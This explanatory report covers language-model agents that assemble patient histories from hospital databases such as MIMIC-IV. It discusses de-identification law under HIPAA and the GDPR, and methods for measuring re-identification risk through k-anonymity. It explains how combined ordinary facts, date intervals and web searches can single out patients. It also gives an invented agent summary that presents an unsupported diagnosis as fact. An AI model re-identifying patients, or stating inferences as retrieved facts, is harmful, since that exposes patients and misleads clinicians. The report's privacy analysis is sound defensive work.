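# Language-model agents that analyse patient record databases: the privacy of de-identified data and the reliability of clinical findings

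## How an agent builds a patient's history from a database

An electronic health record (EHR) is the digital file that a hospital or other care provider keeps on a patient. Admission dates, diagnosis codes, test results and drug orders are stored in tables that software can sort and count. The rest of the record is prose that clinicians write for one another. Until now, researchers have had to use a database language to study thousands of these records, and doctors who wanted one patient's history have had to click through the chart and read it.

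Language models have begun to do some of this work. In September 2026 OpenAI introduced connections that let clinicians query patient charts in ChatGPT for Healthcare, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *New EHR Connection Allows Clinicians to Query Patient Charts Through ChatGPT* (2026). Hospitals can also run a model on their own machines. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Yuksel, 2025) describes an assistant that a European university hospital built into its record system. Over five months, 1,028 users held 14,910 conversations with it, mostly to find information or get help with documentation.

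Some newer systems are agents, which are language models that work in a loop. An agent chooses a tool call, such as a database query, and reads the result before choosing the next step. In a short review of clinical agents, Ardic (2026) sees planning, tool use and this adjustment to intermediate results as what agents add to older decision-support software, and treats human oversight as a deployment safeguard separate from the agent. Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI in medicine*, found 557 studies in searches that ran to July 2026, but most of the evidence came from public benchmarks, simulations, retrospective data and small expert panels, and there have been few tests in routine care.

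How an agent assembles a patient's history affects whether someone could trace the combined record to that patient, even with the name removed, and whether the agent's conclusions about the patient's health are correct.

### Tables, notes and a patient number

A hospital database splits each patient's record among many tables, each for one kind of fact. The admissions table has a row for every hospital stay, with the times of arrival and discharge. The diagnosis table has a row for every diagnosis code from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD). Coding staff assign these codes from the notes, largely for billing. The laboratory table has a row for every measurement, with its time and unit. The prescriptions table shows what a doctor ordered, but the patient may not have taken it. Free-text notes, such as the summary a doctor writes at discharge, are in separate tables.

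A patient number appears in every table and links them, usually alongside a second number for the particular stay. The link is needed because a row in the laboratory table, for example, does not contain the patient's age or the reason for the stay. Anyone who collects every row with the same patient number and sorts the rows by time has a longitudinal record, which is one patient's data from many visits in order.

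The usual language for collecting those rows is SQL (Structured Query Language). An SQL query names the columns wanted, the tables that hold them and the conditions that a row must meet. This one asks for all of one patient's creatinine results, oldest first:

```
SELECT charttime, valuenum
FROM labevents
JOIN d_labitems ON labevents.itemid = d_labitems.itemid
WHERE subject_id = 9000001 AND label = 'Creatinine'
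ORDER BY charttime;
```

The third line is needed because the laboratory table identifies each test by a number, and a separate dictionary table lists the name for each number. A query that omits the dictionary or looks up the wrong entry can still run without an error message.

SQL queries depend on how a particular hospital has laid out its tables. FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources) is the standard format and interface that lets software read and write health records across different systems. It divides data into units called resources, each recording something such as a patient, a prescription or a test result. HL7, the standards organisation behind FHIR, compares resources to filled-in paper forms kept in filing cabinets, with a clerk who accepts requests to search them. A search request looks like the end of a web address. For example, `Observation?patient=9000001&code=2160-0&date=ge2151-01-01`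 retrieves every observation on this patient that has the standard code for creatinine in blood and is dated 1 January 2151 or later.

The forms refer to one another, so software often has to follow a chain of references to answer a simple question. *FHIR-AgentBench* (Lee, Bach and colleagues, 2025) is a test of 2,931 questions about real hospital patients, who had about 9,000 resources each on average. A full record came to around 3 million tokens (the word fragments a language model reads). This was more than the models could hold at once, and attempts to hand over the whole record consistently failed. Yet four-fifths of the questions needed no more than two resources. An agent therefore has to search the record, and it sees only what its searches return.

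### The loop, followed through one patient

In an invented example, a researcher asks an agent to summarise the kidney health of patient 9000001, a 58-year-old woman. Her records are dated in the 2150s because the people who prepared the data moved the dates into the future, a common privacy measure.

The agent starts with the schema, the list of tables and their columns, because it needs the column names to write a query. It then queries the admissions table and finds three admissions for the patient, on 3 March 2151, 9 November 2151 and 14 June 2152. A query to the diagnosis table returns pneumonia and stage 3 chronic kidney disease for the first stay, heart failure for the second, and sepsis with acute kidney failure for the third.

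The agent next checks creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys clear from the blood. A higher level generally means that the kidneys are filtering less. The query above returns one reading from each stay: 1.8, 3.1 and 6.4 milligrams per decilitre. A typical adult value is about 1. Because of the steep rise, the agent searches the notes for "dialysis" and finds one match, in the last discharge summary: "Started dialysis for high potassium. Kidney clinic in two weeks."

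The agent also searches for the ICD code for end-stage kidney disease and finds none. An empty result can mean that the database has no such entry or that the search used the wrong term. Lee and colleagues deliberately kept such questions in their test, and for about 24% of the test's questions the correct answer was that nothing matched. The agent moves on and writes its summary: "58-year-old woman with three admissions in fifteen months and steadily worsening kidney function. Has end-stage kidney disease."

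| Statement | Basis in the database | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Three admissions in fifteen months | Three rows in the admissions table | Retrieved |
| Creatinine of 1.8, 3.1 and 6.4 | Three rows in the laboratory table | Retrieved |
| Dialysis began during the third stay | One line in a discharge summary | Retrieved |
| Kidney function worsened steadily | Three readings, none from between the stays | Inferred |
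| Dialysis continues | Nothing after the third discharge | Inferred |
| Has end-stage kidney disease | No code and no note | Inferred |

The last line is an inferred health status, which is a statement about the patient's condition that the agent derives from the record but that no single entry contains. End-stage kidney disease is a permanent loss of kidney function so severe that the patient needs dialysis or a transplant to live. Sepsis can also shut the kidneys down for a few weeks, and a patient who needs dialysis during that time may recover. All three creatinine readings come from days when this woman was ill enough to be in hospital. A kidney specialist who saw the same entries might well suspect end-stage disease, but would want to know what happened at the clinic. The summary presents the diagnosis in the same way as the number of admissions, so a reader who has only the summary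 cannot tell which of the two came from a table.

### MIMIC-IV

Much of the research on such agents uses the same database, MIMIC-IV (Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care). It holds the records of patients admitted to the emergency department or an intensive care unit at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston between 2008 and 2022. It covers 364,627 people and 546,028 hospital stays (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2024, *MIMIC-IV*). Of those people, 141,175 came only to the emergency department and have no hospital stay on file. A companion set of notes contains 331,794 discharge summaries from 145,915 patients, according to *MTDiag* (2026), a diagnostic test built partly on those notes.

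Johnson and colleagues left the data in MIMIC-IV uncleaned, including implausible values, so that they would resemble what a hospital really stores. That makes MIMIC-IV a fair place to test an agent. However, it covers only one hospital's emergency and intensive care patients, and what happened to them in other hospitals is mostly missing.

To prepare the database for release, Johnson and colleagues removed the identifiers listed in US health privacy law and gave every patient, hospital stay and intensive care stay a random number. In the notes, three underscores replace each name or other identifying detail. Patients over 89 all have their age recorded as 91. Each patient's dates were shifted into the period from 2100 to 2200 by an offset specific to that patient, so two people admitted in "2151" may have been in hospital in different years. A separate column places each patient within a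 range of three real years, such as 2011 to 2013.

MIMIC-IV shifts all of a patient's dates by the same offset, including those in the linked notes and X-rays. Two blood tests taken four hours apart are therefore still four hours apart in the database. Without this, a creatinine series would be useless. The constant offset also preserves the true intervals between a patient's admissions, which for the invented woman are 251 days and then 218.

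Access to MIMIC is free, but users must obtain credentials, complete a course on research with human data and sign a data use agreement. Johnson and colleagues also ask researchers to treat any dataset or model they derive from MIMIC as sensitive. A demonstration version with 100 patients is open to everyone.

### M3

M3 (Al Attrach, Moreira and colleagues, 2025) is a program that connects a language model to the MIMIC-IV database. It is built on the Model Context Protocol, an open standard from the AI company Anthropic for linking models to outside tools. A researcher types a question in ordinary English into a chat application, the model translates it into SQL, and M3 runs the query and returns the rows. The application normally displays the SQL next to the answer, so anyone who reads SQL can check the query. M3 can query the 100-patient demonstration set on a laptop or the full database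 on Google's cloud.

Al Attrach and colleagues' software page for *M3* (2025) lists six tools that closely match the steps of the loop. One lists the tables, one shows a table's columns with some sample rows, and one runs a query. The other three are shortcuts to intensive care stays, laboratory results and the distribution of patients by race. *M3* can require users to sign in, caps the size of a result and the number of requests per user, and uses a filter to reject any query that would change or delete data. Al Attrach and colleagues present these as design features and leave tests against a determined attacker for later. The filter does not stop a permitted query from returning everything about one patient.

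For their evaluation, Al Attrach and colleagues used EHRSQL 2024, a set of questions developed from a survey of hospital staff. Its test portion has 1,167 questions about the demonstration patients. A correct query exists for 934 of them; the other 233 cannot be answered from the database, and the right response is to decline. The researchers drew 100 questions at random from each group. Four members of the research group, two with technical and two with clinical expertise, judged the answers, and at least one judge of each kind assessed every answer.

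Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 got 94 of the answerable questions right. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, a much smaller model that anyone can download, got 93 right. With samples of this size, the 95% confidence intervals run from roughly 87% to 97%, so the difference is too small to show that either model is better. For a hospital, it is more useful that gpt-oss-20B ran on a laptop with 32 gigabytes of memory, so neither the questions nor the patients' data had to leave the building.

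The models' errors are more informative than their scores. When asked how many current patients were 60 or older, Claude counted everyone without a date of death and got 44. The reference answer was 1, because it counted only people still in hospital. When asked about patients with a body mass index between 35.0 and 35.9, gpt-oss-20B reported that the database lacked such data and used a general obesity code instead, although the exact code was there. Al Attrach and colleagues blamed ambiguous wording for the errors on five of the ten questions that at least one model got wrong.

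Al Attrach and colleagues tested only gpt-oss-20B on the unanswerable questions, and it declined to answer 69 times out of 100. Fifteen times it replied from general medical knowledge, for instance by listing the side effects of a sedative. In 12 cases it ran a valid query but mislabelled the result. When asked for invoice numbers, which the database does not contain, it returned event identifiers under that heading. Mislabelled results are the most troubling errors for anyone who relies on a patient summary, because they look exactly like correct ones. The researchers warn that users without expertise will find such mistakes hard to notice.

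Both models date from 2025 and much stronger ones have since appeared, so the percentages are a poor guide to what a current agent would score. They come from 100 patients and from a public benchmark that may have been in the models' training data. On FHIR data, with other models and a tight limit on how much text each could process at once, the best agent that Lee and colleagues tested answered only half of the questions correctly. Better models would not change what the M3 evaluation tests. Every answerable question in it had an answer that a query could compute, so it covers the rows marked "retrieved" in the table above but not whether three creatinine values and a line about dialysis justify a diagnosis.

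M3's six tools are also built around tables, so an agent would have needed more than these to find the line about dialysis. *M4*, a later package that builds on M3, adds a keyword search of the notes and a tool that lists all notes for a given patient. It also supplies ready-made definitions for clinical concepts, including how to stage acute kidney injury and estimate a patient's usual creatinine level. An agent no longer has to improvise these definitions, which removes one source of error. These additions also make it quicker to gather everything about one person.

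### De-identified, pseudonymised, anonymous

Neither MIMIC-IV nor the summary of patient 9000001 contains any names. How much this protects her privacy depends on distinctions that people tend to overlook in everyday speech.

De-identified data are records from which someone has removed listed or risky identifiers, such as names, telephone numbers and exact dates. The term is used mainly in the United States, where the health privacy law HIPAA recognises two methods of de-identification. MIMIC-IV is de-identified in this sense, though some chance of tracing a patient remains.

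In pseudonymised data, a code replaces the patient's identity, and someone holds the key that links the two. For example, a hospital might send out the record of "patient 9000001" and keep a list that matches the number to a name. The recipient may have no access to that list.

Under European law, data are anonymous when they no longer relate to an identifiable person. This standard is much stricter than the removal of names and other direct identifiers, because anything else in the record could still identify the patient.

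De-identification can fail because of quasi-identifiers. These are facts such as age, sex or diagnosis that don't identify anyone on their own but can narrow down who a patient might be when combined. Many women are 58, but fewer of them have been patients at one particular Boston hospital, and fewer still went there three times, at intervals of 251 and 218 days, and began dialysis on the third visit. A colleague who remembers when such a patient was away from work might know enough to recognise her. Working out which real person a de-identified record describes is called re-identification.

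These facts are scattered across database tables with hundreds of thousands of rows. The agent combines them into a summary, and combining them well makes the summary both more useful to a clinician and easier to match to a particular person.

The work can go wrong in two ways. The history can point to a real person, so that anyone who recognises the woman from her age and admissions also learns about her kidneys, heart and sepsis. The history can also be false. If her kidneys recovered in the weeks after discharge but the hospital's database never received the result, the agent can wrongly give her a permanent disease. Checks against one failure do little against the other, since accuracy doesn't make a history harder to trace to a patient, and removing names doesn't correct errors. If both failures happen to the same patient, an employer or insurer who recognises her will believe that she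 has end-stage kidney disease when she does not.

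## Settling what the law and the data agreement allow

Before a hospital or research group runs an agent over patient records, it has to establish the legal status of the data it holds. Under American law, that status depends mainly on what the hospital removed before it released the data, while under European law it depends on who holds the data now and what that holder could do with them. The same file may therefore fall outside privacy law in Boston but be fully covered in Milan. Contracts add further limits, and separate rules on medical devices concern software that guides care.

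### Safe Harbor and Expert Determination

HIPAA binds hospitals, insurers and the companies that handle identifiable health data for them. A hospital may use a patient's chart to treat her, so an agent that summarises the chart for her doctor can work on the identifiable version. If an outside company runs the model, the hospital must first sign a business associate agreement that obliges the company to protect the data. Research on identifiable charts generally needs the patient's authorisation or a waiver from a review board. Many researchers prefer de-identified data because HIPAA no longer applies once the data have been de-identified by either of the two methods it allows.

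The first method, Safe Harbor, requires the hospital to remove 18 types of identifier, including names, telephone numbers and record numbers. The hospital must reduce dates tied to the patient to the year and put all ages over 89 into a single group. It may keep the first three digits of a ZIP code, but only if more than 20,000 people live in the area they cover. These rules are why MIMIC-IV has shifted dates and a single age for its oldest patients. The hospital must also have no actual knowledge that the remaining facts could identify someone, alone or in combination.

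The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which enforces HIPAA, interpreted that last condition narrowly in guidance from 2012. Actual knowledge means clear and direct knowledge. A hospital has it if it notices that a record gives a patient's occupation as "former president of the State University", or if it learns that the intended recipient has a ready way to identify patients. Merely reading research on re-identification does not give a hospital actual knowledge.

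Under Expert Determination, the second method, a qualified expert makes a statistical judgement of the risk that the anticipated recipient could identify a patient from the data, alone or with other reasonably available information. The expert must find that the risk is very small and document the analysis. HIPAA sets no figure for "very small". An expert can approve details that Safe Harbor excludes, such as real admission dates, and can limit the approval to a certain period.

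Neither method fits easily with an agent that combines records after their release. Safe Harbor works item by item, from a list of 18 identifiers. Each row about patient 9000001 complies, and so does the history that the agent builds from the rows, because the gaps of 251 and 218 days between her admissions are not on the list. Weatherhead, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *K-anonymity decay in multi-turn clinical large language model conversations*, examine a similar problem in chatbots, where a clinician reveals details of a patient over several messages. On a strict reading of Safe Harbor, every message without the listed identifiers complies. If the actual-knowledge condition is given weight, a clinician who realises that the details are narrowing down to one patient may fail it. The researchers know of no enforcement action or HHS guidance that settles the question for conversational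 AI.

A released database is a somewhat easier case. The hospital discloses it once, so what matters is what the hospital knows at that point. HIPAA does not bind recipients outside the groups it covers. A software company could therefore let an agent identify a patient by name in Safe Harbor data without breaking HIPAA, though it might well break a contract or a state law. If a hospital re-identifies its own de-identified data, HIPAA protects the data again.

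Expert Determination suits agents better, because the expert has to consider combinations of facts and the recipient's abilities. An expert who approved a database for analysts writing SQL has not assessed an agent that reads every note and searches the web, so a hospital that adds such an agent should ask for a new determination. Weatherhead and colleagues found no published way of applying Expert Determination prompt by prompt, and as far as they know nobody has used it for live conversations. It is more practical to apply it to a fixed database with a fixed set of tools, provided that the expert's report names both.

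### Is Safe Harbor still adequate?

Safe Harbor was partly a response to an early case in which the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney used public records to re-identify the medical records of the governor of Massachusetts. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Paradox of De-identification* that the rule suits tables but not clinical prose. After a hospital removes the date of birth and ZIP code, the diagnosis and incidental details remain, and both are correlated with the patient's identity. For example, from a note that mentions a pregnant patient who loves dressage but names nobody, a reader can infer that she is a woman who probably lives in an affluent area. Jiang and colleagues consider the problem structural because the medical content that makes a note useful also carries information about identity.

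There is a reasonable case for keeping the rule. HIPAA never required zero risk, and a small hospital can follow a list without employing a statistician. The measured risk is also low so far. In Jiang and colleagues' linkage experiment at New York University, the best attack had a 0.34% chance of picking the right patient, even with the hospital's full patient list to choose from. Jiang and colleagues call for redefining the problem but propose no immediate replacement for the rule.

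Jiang and colleagues reply that the acceptable level of risk is a policy question, and that even a low probability of exposure is serious for people with rare medical histories. They also expect attackers with outside knowledge, for example from social media posts, to do better than their experiment did.

Safe Harbor still gives a hospital a clear legal answer, and *Explaining de-identification* (Rijo, 2026) describes the purpose of de-identification as legal rather than technical. Safe Harbor is much weaker as an estimate of risk, because its list of identifiers does not account for how many permitted facts someone has combined. A group that relies on Safe Harbor legally should still measure how identifiable its combined records are.

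### Identifiable to whom? The European test

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data, which is information relating to an identified or identifiable person. Someone is identifiable if the data holder or another party has a means of identifying them and is reasonably likely to use it. The test takes account of cost, time and available technology. A remote theoretical possibility of identification is not enough. According to LexBlog's *EDPB guidelines on anonymisation* (2026), data are anonymous only if the likelihood of identification is "insignificant in reality".

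For years, lawyers disagreed about whether pseudonymised data are personal data for a recipient without the key. The Court of Justice of the European Union addressed the question in *EDPS v SRB* on 4 September 2025. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that handles failing banks, had collected comments from people affected by the collapse of Banco Popular. It sent the comments, labelled with codes, to the consultancy Deloitte and kept the key. Its privacy statement did not mention Deloitte, according to PPC Land's *EDPB replaces 2014 anonymity test with 3 part framework for ad data*.

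The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees privacy in EU institutions, argued that the comments were always personal data because the key existed. Mondaq's *EDPS v SRB* contrasts this absolute position with the Court's relative one, under which pseudonymised data may not be personal data for a recipient who has no reasonable means of identifying anyone. The SRB still had to tell people about Deloitte, because that duty arose when it collected the comments and could identify who wrote them. A hospital has the same duty towards its patients, even if the recipient of their records could never identify them.

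The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national privacy regulators, has since drafted guidance on how to apply the judgment. Its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) would treat a person as identifiable if someone can distinguish her from others and treat her differently, even without knowing her name. For a contractor working on a hospital's behalf, the test is applied from the hospital's position, so the data are personal even if the contractor doesn't have the key. Otherwise hospitals could escape the GDPR by outsourcing. An institute that receives the records and decides for itself how to use them applies the test from its own position. The EDPB took comments on the draft until 30 October 2026, so the final text may differ.

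The draft also has three technical criteria, which concern whether someone can isolate a record, link it to other data or infer something new about the person. Data are safely anonymous if they pass all three and need further analysis if they fail any. The EDPB warns that identification is more likely to succeed against detailed individual records with many attributes, and longitudinal patient records fit that description.

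Italy's privacy regulator, the Garante, applied similar criteria in September 2026, when it fined the health data company IQVIA €7 million. *Who Can Defend Your Anonymised Data?* (Hennis, 2026) describes a database of records going back to 2001 for one million patients of 800 general practitioners. IQVIA considered the data anonymous because codes had replaced the names. But each patient's code stayed the same over the years, so it linked all of that person's diagnoses, prescriptions and tests, which were stored with their year of birth, sex and location. The Garante held that this made it possible to single out patients and identify them by reasonable means, whether or not IQVIA intended to.

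IQVIA also relied on an assessment that rated the risk as low. The Garante replied that the assessment covered only some of the attributes and could leave a risk of singling people out. The free-text fields also contained direct identifiers for 3,370 patients. IQVIA could not benefit from the *SRB* judgment either, because it had designed the whole flow of data rather than merely receiving it. It has reserved the right to appeal. The case is a warning for anyone who runs an agent over European records, because the stable patient number that made the database traceable is also what an agent needs to build a patient's history.

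If the data are personal, the GDPR still allows the analysis but requires a legal basis, an additional ground for using health data (such as providing care, or scientific research with safeguards) and usually an impact assessment, which examines the risks beforehand. The Garante found that IQVIA lacked an adequate legal basis and had not carried out an impact assessment.

### The proposed new definition

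In November 2025, the European Commission tried to write its reading of the *SRB* judgment into the GDPR as part of the Digital Omnibus package. Its draft amended the definition of personal data so that, if a holder could not identify anyone from the data, a later recipient's ability to do so would not by itself make the data personal for that holder. The EDPS, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, said the change "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data".

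The national governments removed the Commission's change. Their position, agreed on 21 October and set out in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), keeps the existing definition and adds provisions on pseudonymisation, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. An earlier Council working paper would have moved the "means reasonably likely" test from the GDPR's preamble into its binding articles and asked the EDPB for an opinion on when pseudonymisation is effective.

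In *Simplification that Delivers* (2026), the Centre for Information Policy Leadership (CIPL) still argues for writing a relative, context-dependent test into the definition of personal data. Tar (2026) reports in *EU digital reform shouldn't amend personal data definition, says key lawmaker* that Marina Kaljurand, who is helping to draft the European Parliament's position, opposes amending the definition. Parliament had not agreed its position when White reported on 22 October, and negotiations between the institutions cannot start until it does. The old definition therefore remains in force in December 2026, and holders have to read it together with the *SRB* judgment.

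### The European Health Data Space

The European Health Data Space, an EU regulation in force since March 2025, sets common rules for access to health data for research and other uses beyond the patient's own care, known as secondary uses. Most of these rules apply from March 2029. A researcher will need a permit from a health data access body, a public authority in the member state. That body will provide anonymised data if they are enough for the purpose. If the researcher shows that they are not, it can provide pseudonymised data without the key.

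The researcher will work in a secure processing environment and may download only results that contain no personal data. An agent would have to run inside that environment, with a model that the operator has approved. The agent could count patients on dialysis and export the total, but the history of patient 9000001 would have to stay inside. Open web search would be hard to reconcile with these rules, since a search query can carry a patient's details out of the environment.

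The regulation forbids attempts to re-identify patients, with fines of up to €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide turnover. It also forbids using the data to make decisions that harm people, such as refusing them insurance or a job. Researchers must report significant findings about a patient's health to the access body, which can lead to the finding being passed on to the patient or her doctor. If an agent wrongly concludes that she has end-stage kidney disease, the mistake could reach her even though the researchers never learn her name.

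### PhysioNet's agreement

For most users of MIMIC-IV, the tightest constraint is the contract they sign with PhysioNet, the repository that distributes the database. Users of PhysioNet's restricted data agree not to try to identify any person or institution in it, not to share access with anyone else, and to use the data only for lawful scientific research. If they find something that might identify a patient, they must report it to PhysioNet.

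The ban on sharing affects any agent that uses a model on another company's servers, because the rows returned by a query go to that company as part of the next prompt. In a notice first posted in April 2023, PhysioNet told users that the agreement forbids sending MIMIC data to companies such as OpenAI through their programming interfaces or pasting it into ChatGPT. It suggested cloud services with suitable privacy terms, such as Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service with human review of prompts switched off. Whether a model is acceptable can therefore depend on the account used to access it. Providers revise their terms, so a research group should check PhysioNet's current notice and keep a copy of the settings it used.

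Running a model on the group's own computer avoids the problem, as does using the open 100-patient demonstration set, on which Al Attrach and colleagues tested M3. Larger projects often need more than these options offer. In *CliniCIRCA*, Zhang, Ishfaq and colleagues (2026) used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to build timelines from the discharge summaries of 1,000 admissions in MIMIC-III, an earlier version of the database, which took almost 62 million tokens. For a run of that size, the service and its retention settings belong in the published methods.

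Researchers often don't report where a language model ran or how they protected patient data. *Considerations for Patient Privacy of Large Language Models in Health Care* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 464 studies that used language models on patient data. Of these, 188 (40.5%) gave no information on where the model ran, and 178 did not report whether they had effective measures to protect the data. The review excluded studies that used only public datasets, so most of the data came from hospitals' own records. Without these details, readers cannot check whether the researchers followed the rules, although the omissions do not prove that anyone broke them.

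Contractual bans on re-identification matter most in the United States, because HIPAA does not forbid an outside recipient from re-identifying de-identified data. California law forbids it, with some exceptions, and requires contracts for the sale or licence of de-identified patient data to ban it if one of the parties lives or does business in the state.

### One dataset in three pairs of hands

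Suppose a hospital copies its kidney patients' records, including those of patient 9000001. It replaces her hospital number with a random code and keeps the key. It removes names from the notes and shifts her dates by a constant offset, so that the copy meets Safe Harbor. The table shows how the copy's likely status depends on who holds it.

| Holder | Under HIPAA | Under the GDPR |
|---|---|---|
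| The hospital, with the key | Copy de-identified; original charts still protected | Personal data |
| A contractor without the key, following the hospital's instructions | De-identified; the contract sets the limits | Personal data, on the EDPB's draft view |
| An independent institute without the key, whose agent can search the web | De-identified, unless the hospital knew that the institute could readily identify patients | Personal data if the search makes identification reasonably likely |

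The contractor and the institute have the same file, and neither can look up a name. The GDPR treats them differently because the contractor acts for the hospital, which can look up names. If the institute kept the file in a closed system with no search tool, it could have a good argument that the data were anonymous in its hands.

Web search weakens that argument. The woman's sister, for example, might have posted a public message on the day of each admission and mentioned dialysis in the last one. The copy has false dates, but the posts would be 251 and 218 days apart, just as the admissions in the database are. An investigator could always have found this match with enough patience. An agent can run thousands of such searches cheaply, and the European test considers both cost and time. The institute, not the agent, is the holder in law, so the institute would be responsible for the result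 even if nobody had asked for a name.

A ban on re-identification counts in the institute's favour. According to Stephenson Harwood's *The EDPB's guidelines on anonymisation* (2026), the draft guidelines presume that people obey legal bans on identification unless evidence shows a concrete risk. Giving an agent an open search tool and a patient's full history could count as such evidence. The institute's case would be much stronger if it also switched off the search tool.

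Under HIPAA, what the hospital knows at the time of release matters, so giving the institute's agent web access a year later would not change the status of the copy. But if the institute had told the hospital before the release that its agent could match patients to public posts, the hospital would probably have had actual knowledge, and the copy would not have met Safe Harbor.

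## Measuring how many patients a combined record could describe

Experts working under HIPAA and European institutes that believe their data are anonymous both have to estimate how easily patients could be identified. Most estimates start with k, the number of people in a stated population who match a given set of facts. If a hospital has treated 50 women in their fifties with chronic kidney disease, k is 50 for that description.

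Latanya Sweeney defined the related term k-anonymity in 2002 as a property of a whole dataset. A dataset is k-anonymous if every combination of quasi-identifiers in it appears in at least k records. For an agent's summary, the k of the individual patient is more useful, because someone who knows only the stated facts and picks one of the matching patients at random has a 1 in k chance of being right.

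### Computing k

Zheng, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Reasoning with LLMs for Privacy Risk Estimation*, write the calculation as k = n × p, where n is the size of the population and p is the probability that a person in it matches all the facts. The simplest way to get p is to multiply the shares of people who match each fact. Suppose that a hospital has 200,000 patients, half of them women, with ages spread evenly over ten decades:

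| Fact added | Share of patients who match | Patients left |
|---|---|---|
| None | All | 200,000 |
| Sex | 1 in 2 | 100,000 |
| Age decade | 1 in 10 | 10,000 |
| Diagnosis at a first visit | 1 in 200 | 50 |
| Condition treated at a second visit | 1 in 50 | 1 |

None of these facts is remarkable, but they narrow the field quickly because each one divides whatever number the earlier facts have left.

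The 1 in the last row is an average, and the real count may be higher. If a matching record exists, each of the other 199,999 patients still has a 1 in 200,000 chance of matching too. *Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models* (Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye, 2019) gives the probability that nobody else matches as (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, which is about 37% here. The paper's companion formula, which also counts correct guesses among several matches, gives a 63% chance that a match is correct. One more fact, shared by 1 patient in 10, would raise these figures to about 90% and 95%.

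### When the facts are related

Multiplying the shares assumes that the facts are independent, and medical facts rarely are. Zheng and colleagues give the example of a woman who writes online that she is autistic and has social anxiety. A language model multiplied the prevalence rates of the two conditions as if the conditions were unrelated. Social anxiety is much more common among autistic people than in the general population, so the true k was larger than the model's estimate.

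The same thing can happen in the hospital example. Suppose the first diagnosis is chronic kidney disease and the second visit is for heart failure. Heart failure might affect 1 in 50 of all patients but 1 in 5 of those with kidney disease. Then 10 patients remain instead of 1.

Correlation can also make k smaller. Suppose instead that the patient is a man with breast cancer, a diagnosis that again applies to 1 patient in 200. The method in the table gives 50 matches on sex, age and diagnosis. But men account for only about 1 in 100 cases of breast cancer, so about 10 of the 1,000 patients with the disease are men, and perhaps one of them is in the right decade of age.

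The remedy is to use conditional probabilities, measuring each new share among the people who already match the earlier facts. The 1 in 50 for heart failure then becomes the 1 in 5 found among kidney patients. In principle the facts can come in any order, but some orders are easier because the statistics exist. Zheng and colleagues built a method in which a language model chooses the order, identifies which facts depend on one another and estimates each share. The method's estimate was within a factor of five of the human annotators' figure for 73% of the test texts, which were Reddit posts and chatbot conversations. That is accurate enough for a rough warning, but anyone who holds the patient database can do better by counting the matches directly, which takes every correlation in the data into account.

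### Several visits

For a patient with several visits, the count is an intersection. An analyst lists all the patients who match what is known about the first visit, does the same for each later visit, and keeps only the patients who are on every list. In symbols, where Sₜ is the set of patients who match visit t:

k = |S₁ ∩ S₂ ∩ … ∩ S_T|

Suppose 400 patients match the first stay of the invented patient 9000001, 900 match her second and 250 match her third. At most 250 patients can match all three, and the number may well be 1. Checking each stay separately would therefore miss most of the risk. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *PrivMeSA* that, in emergency department records, the median k for the facts one system disclosed fell from 12 for a single visit to 1 once a patient's visits were linked.

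SQL has a command for this. The following query counts the patients who have a code for stage 3 chronic kidney disease and a code for sepsis:

```
SELECT COUNT(*) FROM (
  SELECT subject_id FROM diagnoses_icd WHERE icd_code = 'N183'
  INTERSECT
  SELECT subject_id FROM diagnoses_icd WHERE icd_code = 'A419'
) AS matches;
```

MIMIC-IV contains codes from both the ninth and tenth revisions of the ICD, but this query searches only for codes from the tenth. It would miss patients with the older codes and so underestimate k.

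Dates reduce the number of patients a record could describe even faster than diagnoses do. In *Quantifying the effects of pseudonymisation on epidemiological research reliability*, Cohen, Jacob and colleagues (2026) studied the records of 1,938,898 patients of the Paris public hospitals. They simulated an attacker who knew a patient's sex, date of birth, dates of admission and discharge, hospitals visited and any date of death, but no medical information. With unaltered dates, 94% of patients' records were unique on those facts. A constant date offset like MIMIC-IV's lowered uniqueness only slightly, because it preserves the intervals between dates.

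Cohen and colleagues also tried to guarantee a k of at least 5 by deleting every record that fell short, which removed more than 99% of the records. When they shifted the dates first, the median loss was still 88%. They assumed an attacker who knew a great deal, including an exact date of birth, which MIMIC-IV does not contain. Still, a hospital that wants to keep detailed longitudinal records can't expect to make each patient match at least four others. It can use k to measure how exposed patients are, but it will need other protections.

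### How quickly k falls

Weatherhead and colleagues measured how k shrinks as a clinician tells a chatbot more about a patient. An agent that reads one table after another accumulates facts in much the same way. They used 133,262 synthetic patients from Synthea, a program that generates artificial health records, because they feared that publishing such statistics about a real hospital would help attackers. They drew 5,000 of these patients at random, revealed up to 11 facts about each, one at a time, and counted how many of the 133,262 still matched after each fact.

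The facts were decade of age, sex, race, ethnicity, marital status, main condition, second condition, main medication, whether the patient had had a procedure, whether the patient had an allergy, and the year of the first visit. Weatherhead and colleagues tried three orders:

| Order of disclosure | Median steps until k fell below 5 |
|---|---|
| Demographics first, then clinical details, as doctors usually present a case | 7 |
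| Random, with 30 shuffles for each patient | 8 |
| Rarest fact first | 4 |

After the last step, k was below 11 for 86.2% of the patients, below 5 for 79.9% and exactly 1 for 64.6%. These percentages are the same for all three orders because the final k depends only on which facts have been revealed. In the usual clinical order, the decade of age alone cut the median k from 133,262 to about 13,700. Ethnicity and the main condition then caused the largest drops, and k reached single digits by the seventh or eighth step.

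The percentages may not carry over to a real hospital. Synthea generates many attributes independently, whereas real diseases cluster. A common pairing, such as diabetes with the drug metformin, would leave more matching patients than the simulation suggests, and an unusual pairing would leave fewer. Synthea also records ancestry in fine detail, which probably exaggerates the drop at the ethnicity step. On the other hand, the researchers left out laboratory values and free text and revealed only one medication per patient. An agent working on a full chart would have those details and the full medication list, which could reduce the number of matching patients further.

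The same 11 facts would usually match more patients in MIMIC-IV, because it covers nearly three times as many people. Any single figure is less certain than the general pattern, which is that a handful of ordinary facts is enough to isolate many patients. An agent may collect that many facts in its first few queries.

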